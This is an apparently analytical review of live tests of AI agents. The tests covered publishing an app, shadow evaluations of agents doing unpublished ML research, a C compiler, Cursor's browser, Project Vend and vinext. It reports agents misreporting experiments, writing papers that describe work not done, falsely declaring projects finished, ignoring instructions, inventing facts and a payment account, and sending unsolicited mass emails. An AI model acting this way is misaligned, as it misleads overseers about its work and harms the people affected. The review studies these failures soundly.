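These figures allow a rough estimate of when the change happened. Suppose that monitoring cost $35 an hour for the first *h* hours and $3 an hour for the rest of the 240 hours. Then

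35*h* + 3(240 − *h*) = 975,

so *h* is about 8. On this simple model, the agent changed its method within the first day. If it had continued at $35 an hour, ten days of monitoring would have cost $8,400.

The estimate for 30-minute checks also depends on when the agent changes its method. At 12 checks an hour, each check cost about $2.90 before the change and $0.25 after it. If the agent had again changed its method after eight hours, the total would have been about $160. If it had instead needed about 96 checks before changing, the change would have come only after two days, and the total would have been about $375. Either way, checking every 30 minutes would have saved well over half the money. A short conventional program could have saved nearly all of it by checking the status itself and running the agent only when something changed.

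Kapoor and colleagues attribute the lost login details to poor memory management. The agent had also shortened its memory files, but the paper does not connect the two events or say which came first. If the agent shortened the files first, it may have saved money partly by discarding information that it later needed. The released logs should show the order.

The total also depends on how long Apple takes to review the app. Jonathan Small's article *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%* (2026) cited a report that approval times had risen from 24 hours to as many as 30 days, as people used AI tools to produce more apps. Apple disputed this and said that it processed 90% of submissions within 48 hours. If the agent had followed the same spending pattern, monitoring would have cost about $400 for a 48-hour review and about $2,400 for a 30-day one. The $1,000 figure is therefore a poor guide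 to the general cost of publishing an app with an agent. The $25 for building and submitting is more informative because it doesn't depend on Apple's review time.

### The disclosure to Apple

The team told Apple's product security staff about the experiment four weeks before it published the result. MWM gives 16 March 2026 as the app's release date, so the team probably contacted Apple within days of that date. The team was worried about spam because if an agent can publish one simple app with little help, somebody could use many agents to submit thousands.

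Kapoor and colleagues argue that the setup would not deter a spammer, who has to do it only once. Spread over 1,000 apps, the $50 and eight hours of work come to five cents and about 29 seconds per app. The main expense would then be the $25 for each app, or $25,000 in total.

This calculation leaves out some of the human work. Apple requires a person to approve each release and to confirm logins, so a spammer would need people for as long as the submissions continued. The setup may also have to be repeated, because a spammer who loses a developer account has to create another. Apple closed 193,000 of these accounts over fraud concerns in 2025, according to MacRumors. These obstacles would slow a spammer down, but nothing in the run suggests that they would stop one who could pay for some human help.

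Apple has since tightened its guideline on spam, in a June 2026 update reported in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple already rejected apps in overcrowded categories unless they were unusually good. It has now added simple timers, wallpaper and sound effects to the list of those categories, and warns that it may remove existing apps that attract no customers or receive no updates. Breathing apps are not on the list, and MacRumors does not link the change to the CRUX disclosure.

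App review may also have slowed. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (October 2026), anonymous game studios described waits of up to several weeks. Anyone who repeated the CRUX test now would face stricter rules and perhaps a longer wait. If the new agent failed, the evaluators would need to check whether Apple would still accept the original app before blaming the agent.

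## Second case: agents attempt two unpublished research questions

In the second CRUX test, agents had six days to answer the research questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The team had rehearsed on the same two questions and changed the setup afterwards. It also intervened three times during the main runs.

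Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers but cannot see their paper. They developed it because the two usual ways to test whether AI can do AI research have serious gaps. Benchmarks test whether an agent can improve a fixed measure, such as a model's accuracy, but not whether it can choose a hypothesis or decide what evidence would settle a question. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but acceptance depends heavily on chance. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones.

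The original authors have spent months on the question, so they can tell whether an answer is correct and new. The agent can't find their answer online or remember it from training. The weakness is that the authors know an AI system wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach.

### The questions and the setup

The first paper, which the team calls Personas, is about the personality of language models. Training a model further on cheerful texts, for example, changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The agent had to find out whether such changes can serve as coordinates for personality traits, which would let a developer measure, adjust and combine the traits. It also had to test whether the traits affect a behaviour that the model had not been trained to show.

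The second paper, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables, for instance in medicine or finance. The user supplies labelled examples along with the new cases, and accuracy drops without warning if the new cases differ too much from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data changes in a harmless way, such as in scale. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

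The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each main run used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, on a Linux machine with access to the open web. The agent had $3,000 of credit for its own model calls and a separate allowance for GPUs, and it could check its spending and remaining time at any point. A subagent that saw only the finished paper could review it using a NeurIPS form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

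### What the dry runs changed

The team first tried GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, but it could not use OpenClaw effectively. The team then ran Opus 4.8 on both questions with reasoning off. These agents skimmed the literature and handed in barely readable papers within a few days, with time left. The team did not think the papers were worth the original authors' attention. For the main runs, the team turned reasoning on and chose the "extra-high" setting instead of the maximum, because agents had often timed out at the maximum.

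Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more reasoning improved the results. The main papers were better, but the team had also changed its instructions in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The agents still settled too early despite a new instruction, a 48-hour exploration rule that a subagent could overrule. The Personas agent set aside about 42 hours to compare three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent kept exploring into the second day but committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

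The wording of the rule may explain part of this, because it restricted when an agent could write but not when it could settle on an idea. An agent could obey it and still spend most of the 48 hours gathering evidence for its first choice. The team could have required each agent to test several approaches to the same standard before choosing one. That might have failed too, because the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run and later ignored them.

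The team also studied the dry-run logs by hand. It then gave the results and logs to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and asked it to revise the scaffold to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules throughout the scaffold, but none of this seemed to address the main problems. Working out from a log which instruction would improve an agent's judgement is much harder than seeing that a tool has crashed.

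### Rehearsing on the questions of the main run

The dry runs used the same two questions as the main runs. This made them realistic, but also meant the team had seen agents fail at those questions before the main runs began.

The team's rule of making only changes that suit machine-learning research in general protects the test only partly, because a general instruction can still come from knowledge of the test. For example, if a dry-run agent had tried out its alarm only on artificial data, the team could have told all agents to use real data. That is sound advice for almost any project in the field, but it would also have answered one of the main objections to this particular paper.

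The scores were so low that tuning cannot have raised them much, and the TabPFN agent in the main run still relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. Tuning would become a serious problem if a later agent succeeded on the same questions with this scaffold. The Personas question is no longer suitable in any case, because its authors have since published their paper and a new agent could find it online.

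Evaluators could lower the risk by rehearsing on a different question, perhaps one from an already public paper. The rehearsal would still expose crashes, missing credentials and timeouts, and probably the habit of settling too early, which appeared with both of these questions. The evaluators would miss faults that only the real question brings out, but they would keep that question fresh for the main run. Fresh questions are scarce because each one needs researchers willing to share unpublished work and grade the result.

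Kirgis and colleagues base their findings on five runs: two dry runs without reasoning, the two main runs and a later rerun with another model. This count leaves out the early attempt with GPT-5.3 Codex and, apparently, the dry runs that timed out at maximum reasoning. Nothing suggests that an omitted run succeeded, so the omission hardly affects a negative verdict. But if one of the five had produced an acceptable paper, readers would have needed the total number of runs to judge how often an agent succeeds.

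### Three interventions during the main runs

The first intervention dealt with crashes. Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to its models' reasoning, and the way OpenClaw ran the agent conflicted with these signatures, which crashed the session. The two full dry runs could hardly have revealed the fault, because the model's reasoning was turned off. A full dry run with the final settings probably would have revealed it.

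The team's patch restarted the session after each crash and pointed the agent back to its project files, with a short note about the error. Each time, the agent lost the context it had built up. There were 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and all 19 appear as one item on the list of interventions.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts affected the outcome, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite having very different numbers of restarts. This is weak evidence, since the runs dealt with different questions and the one with more restarts received the lower score. Context lost in the restarts could also help explain why the agents forgot some of their instructions.

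The second intervention was the 24-hour extension, which is part of the six-day headline figure. The Personas agent used nine hours of the added day to test a new method on three powerful graphics chips. The method clearly failed, and the agent recorded the result and stopped. The TabPFN agent had stopped work 3.5 hours before the first deadline, and the team granted the extension 63 minutes before that deadline. The agent submitted its final draft two hours before the new deadline, with another "Weak Reject" from its own reviewer and 59% of its model credit unspent.

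Lack of time was therefore not the agents' main problem. The original authors graded only the finished papers, so nobody knows whether the extra day raised the scores. Without supervision, the agents would have stopped at the five-day drafts.

The third intervention, the request for a more accessible rewrite, did not make the papers clear. David Africa of the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper and gave it one point out of four for clarity. The TabPFN paper got two. Both papers were scored after the rewrite, so the scores probably overstate how clearly the agents write without help.

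People also provided credentials and set up the code repository. The team does not count this among the three interventions, presumably because it was part of the setup.

### How the original authors graded the papers

The reviewers used a form modelled on the one that NeurIPS gives its referees.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
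| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (Reject) | 1 of 6 (Strong Reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried basing its alarm on several signals from inside the model. None beat simpler methods, and the agent concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Nguyen's own experience these particular signals do not work, so the agent was wrong only in generalising from the cases it had tested.

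The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data. According to Nguyen, the method largely copied earlier work.

In the Personas paper, the agent hand-picked five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained models on texts typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. Africa objected that this could be circular, because a model can pick up the vocabulary without changing more deeply. The agent also found that its method was no better than an existing one when both had the same capacity, so it was unclear what the new method was good for.

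Both reviewers nevertheless praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. One side result interested Africa. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

The agents did all of the engineering except fixing the OpenClaw bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. But both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review. Both also cited fewer sources than the original authors' papers. The Personas paper cited 16, compared with 52 in the original, and the TabPFN paper cited 36,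 compared with 69.

### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated a failure there as final. Their reviewing subagent was too lenient. It never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but it mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the human reviewers rejected without hesitation.

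The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised, along with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but dull. When the reviewing tools disagreed, both agents relied too much on the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

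Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well as the AI reviewers did. Their reviews therefore don't show whether AI systems can recognise good research. Testing this would require giving the same reviewers some good papers, such as the original authors' own. If the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, developers could train agents on their verdicts, even if AI systems can't yet produce good research.

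A third failure was that neither agent abandoned its project and started again. They often reran single experiments but rarely used their ability to start a subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had more than 100 hours left. The test may have contributed to this. It required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had no answer, so writing up a negative result was the easiest way to comply.

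The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credit, although the team had encouraged them to use it. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from texts by people, who work much more slowly.

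The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions. Both papers exceeded the length limits for the paper and the abstract. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the best reviewing tool available to it, but only one agent used its credit.

The co-authors disagree about the underlying cause. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see an inability to let go of an early conclusion. A single weakness could also produce several of the five failures, since an agent that settles on an idea after five hours has less reason to start again and less to spend its money on.

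### A rerun with another model and scaffold

In a survey before the experiments, eight of twelve collaborators thought that a better scaffold might rescue a failed run, and three more were sure it would. The team therefore repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with the same limits on time and credit. The agent received nearly all the same instructions in a single file, which it reread at every turn. If it stopped while time and money remained, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work.

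The new agent again ran experiments that were too small, and it made no original contribution. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. Like the first agent, it reported a negative result honestly, and its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. Its one important improvement was to find and use a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

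The two agents mismanaged their budgets in opposite ways. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, about $60 an hour, and left nearly 100 hours unused. The Opus agent spent roughly $1,230 in about 142 hours, or less than $9 an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of the money testing hypotheses and began to scale up its chosen solution only when little was left. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing, which it used up in a couple of drafts.

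Kirgis and colleagues count both patterns as poor resource awareness, but the scaffold may account for part of the difference. The Opus agents finished early with money left, but the Codex agent could not because the scaffold sent it back to work. The rerun is therefore stronger evidence for the other shared failures, especially the weak experiments and the lack of an original idea, than for poor resource awareness.

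It also makes it less likely that OpenClaw's crashes caused those failures. It doesn't separate the effects of the model and the scaffold, since the team changed both at once. A flaw in the question or the common instructions could also have affected both agents. The team spent less effort refining the Codex scaffold. The paper gives no scores from the original authors for this draft, so the verdict on it is the team's own.

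### What the collaborators had forecast

The twelve collaborators received a full description of the scaffold but not the research questions. One did not answer the question about events in the logs, so some totals below are out of 11.

| Possible outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors give at least a weak accept | Median chance of 30% | Neither paper came close |
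| The agent gives a new, defensible answer or impresses the reviewer, but the paper isn't acceptable | Median chance of 60% | Some findings of interest, but no real answer |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it cannot resolve | 9 of 11 | No, with the help of one patch |
| The agent reports results selectively | 7 of 11 | The team found no hidden or misrepresented results |
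| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| The agent misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 | Five times by subagents, but the main agent caught each case |

The collaborators' estimates for the top level of success ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven of the twelve correctly named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure, and only one named execution.

Their largest error was being too pessimistic about engineering, since the agents solved nearly every technical problem they met. The forecast was less wrong about the system as a whole. The agents had not fixed the crashes in OpenClaw themselves, and the crashes would have continued without the patch. The nine pessimists underestimated the model, but they might have been right if nobody had been available to repair the system.

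Two other outcomes are open to interpretation. The forecast of moderate success came true if a good literature review and a minor finding count as impressing the reviewer, but not if the agent had to answer the question. The seven had also predicted selective reporting. Africa wrote that the results in the Personas paper "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", which is close to that prediction, although the agent did not hide anything.

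The collaborators recorded their forecasts before they saw any results, so hindsight could not influence them. But the forecasts were not fully independent. Africa and a colleague, Konstantinos Voudouris, took part in the survey although they had helped write the Personas paper and so knew one of the two questions. They also reviewed the agent's version, so they helped decide whether their own forecasts came true.

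### Newer agents and the promised follow-up

Kirgis and colleagues announced further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and they were seeking access. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team also said it planned regular shadow evaluations and wanted people who disagreed with its views to join the core team. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any of these runs.

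Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents by related methods in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas that would extend the scientists' own papers. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up paper on every idea, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. The agents tended to check their own work too leniently, backtrack too little and reduce the scope of the task, much as the CRUX agents had.

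In early trials of this test, the researchers noticed that agents often stopped before finishing a paper, so they allowed up to five rounds in which the system relaunched the agent and had it check its own work. The same rule applied to every agent.

The two studies seem to disagree about how honestly agents report their work. Lee and colleagues found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, usually because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. Of the nine agents, only GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ever passed. Opus 4.8, the model in the main CRUX runs, failed all 15 times, but the CRUX team found no significant misrepresentation in that model's two papers.

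Different standards may explain much of the gap. The integrity check also covered mismatches between a paper and its code or stated method, and a single failed item failed the whole paper. Nguyen's review of the TabPFN paper describes such a mismatch, between the alarm in the main text and the one in the appendix, so that paper might have failed too. The judge in the larger study was an AI system based on GPT-6 Astra, and it may have favoured the agent that used the same model, which had the best integrity record, with 11 passes out of 15.

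Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also gives a negative answer, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

The CRUX result may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November review of public models, concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The CRUX runs tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Both of those failed to meet the full standard in the study by Lee and colleagues, but in that study scientists chose the research direction and stated the conditions for success in advance. No one has yet published a shadow evaluation of either model, in which the agent has to make those choices itself.

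## How people stepped in during other published live tests

In the large live tests that other groups published in 2025 and 2026, people rewrote the agent's instructions, gave it new tools or tests, or reorganised a whole team of agents. They seldom carried out a step of the task themselves. After changes to the instructions, tools or team, the final result comes from a different system than the one that began the task, even if nobody intervened during the last run.

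Kapoor and colleagues label the human role in each of their ten surveyed trials as setup-only, monitoring, collaborative or mixed. Only one trial is mixed, because people guided some of its runs and left others alone. These are the labels for four large projects:

| Project | Length | Reported cost | Result | Survey's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Builds the Linux kernel and many other programs | Monitoring |
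| Cursor's browser | About a week for the longest run | "Trillions of tokens", no dollar figure | Displays real web pages with visible faults | Setup-only |
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month | Not disclosed | The shop lost money | Monitoring |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | Not disclosed | Few weeks with a loss | Monitoring |
| Cloudflare's vinext | One week | About $1,100 | Covers 94% of the functions of the software it imitates | Collaborative |

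### The C compiler and its changing tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a loop that ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, starting a new session whenever one ended. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, worked on its own copy of the code, and merged the result into a shared version. No agent directed the others, and none had internet access. Carlini specified what the compiler had to do and a few features of its design, and left the rest to the agents.

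He put most of his own effort into the tests, because an unattended agent depends on them to tell whether it is making progress. He watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Agents would also spend hours running the full set, so he added an option to run a 1% or 10% sample.

The largest repair came when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or small program, but the kernel was a single huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

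Carlini wrote a new test program that used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the rest. If it failed, the program could compile some of those files with GCC as well and try again. Halving the group each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Different agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled a particular pair of files, and finding those pairs took another search method.

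Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with automatic checks that stopped changes from breaking working code.

A count of interventions should treat the kernel repair and the automatic checks differently. The agents got stuck on the kernel largely because Carlini's setup gave them no good way to divide a single large task, so the stall was mostly a fault of the scaffold. The automatic checks were closer to avoidable help, because they addressed a weakness of the agents, which broke their own working code. The checks only partly fixed this. When Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke old ones.

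Using GCC as a reference also limits how far the result applies to other projects. The agents found their kernel bugs by comparing their compiler with a finished one, and a team building something new has no such reference.

Carlini changed what the agents could do while the project was under way, so "monitoring" is too weak a label for this work. He described the agents as working without active human intervention, which is accurate only in the sense that nobody sat in on their sessions. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) includes the qualification in its title.

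Readers can work out why Carlini made the main repairs and roughly in what order, and the code's public history shows which tasks the agents claimed. But Carlini gives no dates for the repairs and doesn't say how many hours he worked. The $20,000 covers only the use of the model, so the total cost of such a compiler would also include the working time of an expert who knew how to find out why 16 agents were stuck.

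### Cursor's browser and the move to a hierarchy

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in January 2026 that its agents had written a web browser, FastRender, with more than a million lines of code. Wilson Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the aim was to see how far agents could get with projects that usually take human teams months. Lin had started FastRender as a side project in November 2025.

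*Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer follow-up, describes the designs that failed. Lin first asked a single agent to plan a browser engine and repeatedly told it to keep going, but it lost track of its work and announced success far too early. Lin then split the project into parts, manually started an agent for each and nudged the ones that stopped. More work got done, but the results were hardly better because the agents could not communicate.

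In the next design, all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it so that no two agents claimed the same task. But agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, so twenty agents spent most of their time waiting and got through about as much work as two or three. Lin tried a version without locks, which reduced the waiting. Still, no agent was responsible for the whole project, so they all avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

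Lin then gave the agents different roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor took charge of it and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This worked better, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker. When Lin merged the planner into the executor, the combined agent had too many jobs. It went to sleep at random, stopped other agents and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

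In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, then reports what it did and any possible problems. Lin had also tried an agent that checked and merged all the workers' code, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

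The hierarchy probably helped, since it directly addressed the lack of responsibility in the flat group. Its share of the improvement is unknown because, over the same period, Lin also moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and rewrote the prompts, which he considers more important than the model or the scaffold.

The survey's "setup-only" label fits the final week-long run. Lin reports that the run needed no intervention once it had started. Lin also told the software developer Simon Willison, in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that the only way to influence a run was to stop it.

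The label does not fit the project as a whole. Lin changed the instructions as he found gaps in them. The agents had spent time on obscure features, so he needed to be clearer about priorities. They neglected speed until he explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits. The instructions for a later run listed the software libraries they were not allowed to use. Stopping a run and starting another with better instructions can steer a project as much as messaging a working agent, but a count of interventions during runs would not include it.

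Some code in the browser also carried over from earlier designs, although the final system made the vast majority of the changes. Lin told Willison that Taffy, an outside library for page layout, was added very early in the project.

The published accounts don't make clear which design built the browser. Lin's January post says the system that built it included a judge, but the follow-up says he removed the judge before arriving at the final design. The accounts explain the reasons for each redesign unusually well, but readers can't use them to match the designs to dates or parts of the code. Cursor logged every message and command with a timestamp, so it has the data to do this.

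The cost is harder still to establish. Kapoor and colleagues estimate about 3 billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000, but Lin writes of trillions of tokens. A screenshot in Willison's interview supports a figure much closer to Lin's. It shows one machine that had processed 13.4 billion tokens in about 46 hours, with some 120 agents working on a single part of the browser. At the project's peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once. If they had all kept up that rate for a week, they would have processed

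13.4 billion × (2,000 ÷ 120) × (168 ÷ 46) ≈ 800 billion tokens.

This estimate is rough because the screenshot comes from a later run and 2,000 was a maximum. But it is more than 250 times the survey's figure, so the survey's dollar estimate is probably far too low as well.

### Project Vend between its two phases

Anthropic's office shop changed even more between the first and second reports on it. *Project Vend* covers about a month in 2025 when an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, sold goods from a small fridge and some baskets. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

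Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid, gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of suitable tools and instructions.

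For phase two, described in a second *Project Vend* report (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They rewrote the instructions and gave Claudius a system for tracking customers, a proper web browser, a stock list showing what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both were realistic.

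The new setup also added two agents. One designed and sold custom goods such as T-shirts, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. The other, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was meant to impose financial discipline. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved nearly nine in ten requests for lenient treatment of customers, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Seymour Cash.

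By the later part of phase two, weeks with a loss had become rare, partly because of changes outside the agents. Employees had grown tired of haggling with Claudius, and Andon Labs had bought a laser engraver that made some of the metal cubes profitable. The model, the tools and the customers' behaviour all changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic could have learned more by running the old model with the new tools for a few weeks. It acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases, because work on the setup continued throughout.

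People also stepped in several times. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to make a contract setting a future price for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When Claudius announced that an employee had won an election for chief executive, the project's overseers had to take back control.

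Only the last of these is clearly an intervention by the evaluators. The employees who gave legal advice were customers, and a human shopkeeper also learns from customers. Their help was therefore part of the shop's environment, although an ordinary shop would rarely have customers so well informed. But Anthropic concludes that the agents needed a great deal of human support, and people also had to approve every purchase. The word "monitoring" understates this involvement, as does Lichtenberg's (2026) press account, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, which describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input".

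The survey also overstates how far phase two fixed the failures of phase one. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both setups, and the reporters still found ways to get goods for free. Claudius had become much better at dealing with honest customers but remained easy to manipulate.

A chart in Anthropic's second report shows when a few of the changes happened, including when the shop gained its customer records and new locations. The report describes the rescues only in anecdotes and gives no total, so readers can't tell whether the shop needed one a week or one a day.

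### How much one engineer directed vinext

Next.js is a widely used framework for building websites. In February 2026, Steve Faulkner announced in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that one engineer and an AI model had produced a replacement for it at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The engineer used the model, Claude, through a programming tool called OpenCode.

According to sysdesign-wiki's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week (vinext)* (2026), a summary of the announcement, the engineer directed the AI through more than 800 sessions, or about 115 a day, at an average cost of roughly $1.40 each. If he started each session himself, he was giving new directions every few minutes of a working day, but he may have been much less involved if many ran in parallel or started automatically. The totals don't show which was the case, or how many sessions corrected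 a mistake rather than added something new.

Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, told Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* that no human hands had been on the keyboard. An engineer could still have directed the work closely without writing any of the code, by deciding what to build next, rejecting bad work and choosing another approach.

Existing human work also made the task easier. Vinext is a plugin for Vite, an established tool that prepares a website's code for use, according to the trade publication LeadDev. Kapoor and colleagues note that Vite supplied much of the functionality and that Next.js already had extensive tests. The agent therefore had a clear target and could check its work constantly, as Carlini's agents could. The result, which cost $1,100, is a poor guide to how an agent would do at building an original framework with no tests to copy.

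"Collaborative" fits vinext, but the label is very broad. The survey also applies it to a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent had full freedom to adjust the training of a small language model and ran about 100 experiments overnight. Karpathy built the system and let it run, which sounds closer to "setup-only".

Readers can check vinext by installing it and running its more than 2,000 tests, but they would need the instructions from the 800 sessions to reconstruct the engineer's part. The announcement mentions early on that customers already use vinext in production, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* found the warning that the software is experimental buried halfway through.

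### Two trials with little help

In February 2025 Anthropic broadcast Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. The agent got stuck in a cave for about 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25. Kapoor and colleagues label this trial "setup-only" in their table, but their text cites it as an example of an evaluation with human intervention, so it is unclear whether people stepped in during the run.

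Nobody cut that long failure short, so viewers learned how badly the agent could get stuck. If a helper had moved it out of the cave, they would have seen how it coped with the rest of the game but learned less about the failure.

AI Village, run by AI Digest since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat. The agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity or finding subscribers for a newsletter, and the project costs about $50,000 a year. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents invented facts, got stuck in unproductive loops and struggled with basic tasks on screen, and that some tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Agents from late 2025 did noticeably better. Here too, the later results come from a different system, although the main change was newer models.

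### The dispute over the compiler and the browser

The compiler and the browser drew both admiration and scorn. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people disagreed because the projects did not make clear what they were measuring. Admirers saw agents work productively for days on a hard, well-defined task, while critics saw software that did not work properly for its users.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. However, the first complaint on the project's GitHub page was that the compiler could not handle "hello world", the one-line program that beginners write. A compiler can fail at this and still build the Linux kernel because the kernel includes nearly everything it needs, whereas even a tiny ordinary program requires the compiler to find the standard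 C library on the user's machine.

Carlini himself had disclosed serious limitations. The compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation turned off. On ordinary PC processors, the code for one early stage of starting Linux must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage. The demonstration in the video also used GCC's tools for the last steps of turning code into a finished program.

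Criticizing Carlini for an unclear aim is therefore a little unfair. He wrote that he had designed the project to test what models can "just barely achieve", and he warned that the compiler could not yet replace a real one. But he also invited readers to try it on their favourite C projects, and those who did naturally judged it as a product.

The charge fits Cursor better. Its January post stated a research aim but did not explain how to build the browser or how well it worked. Two days later, the blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The blogger tried the 100 most recent versions, found that none compiled cleanly, and suspected that the browser had never worked.

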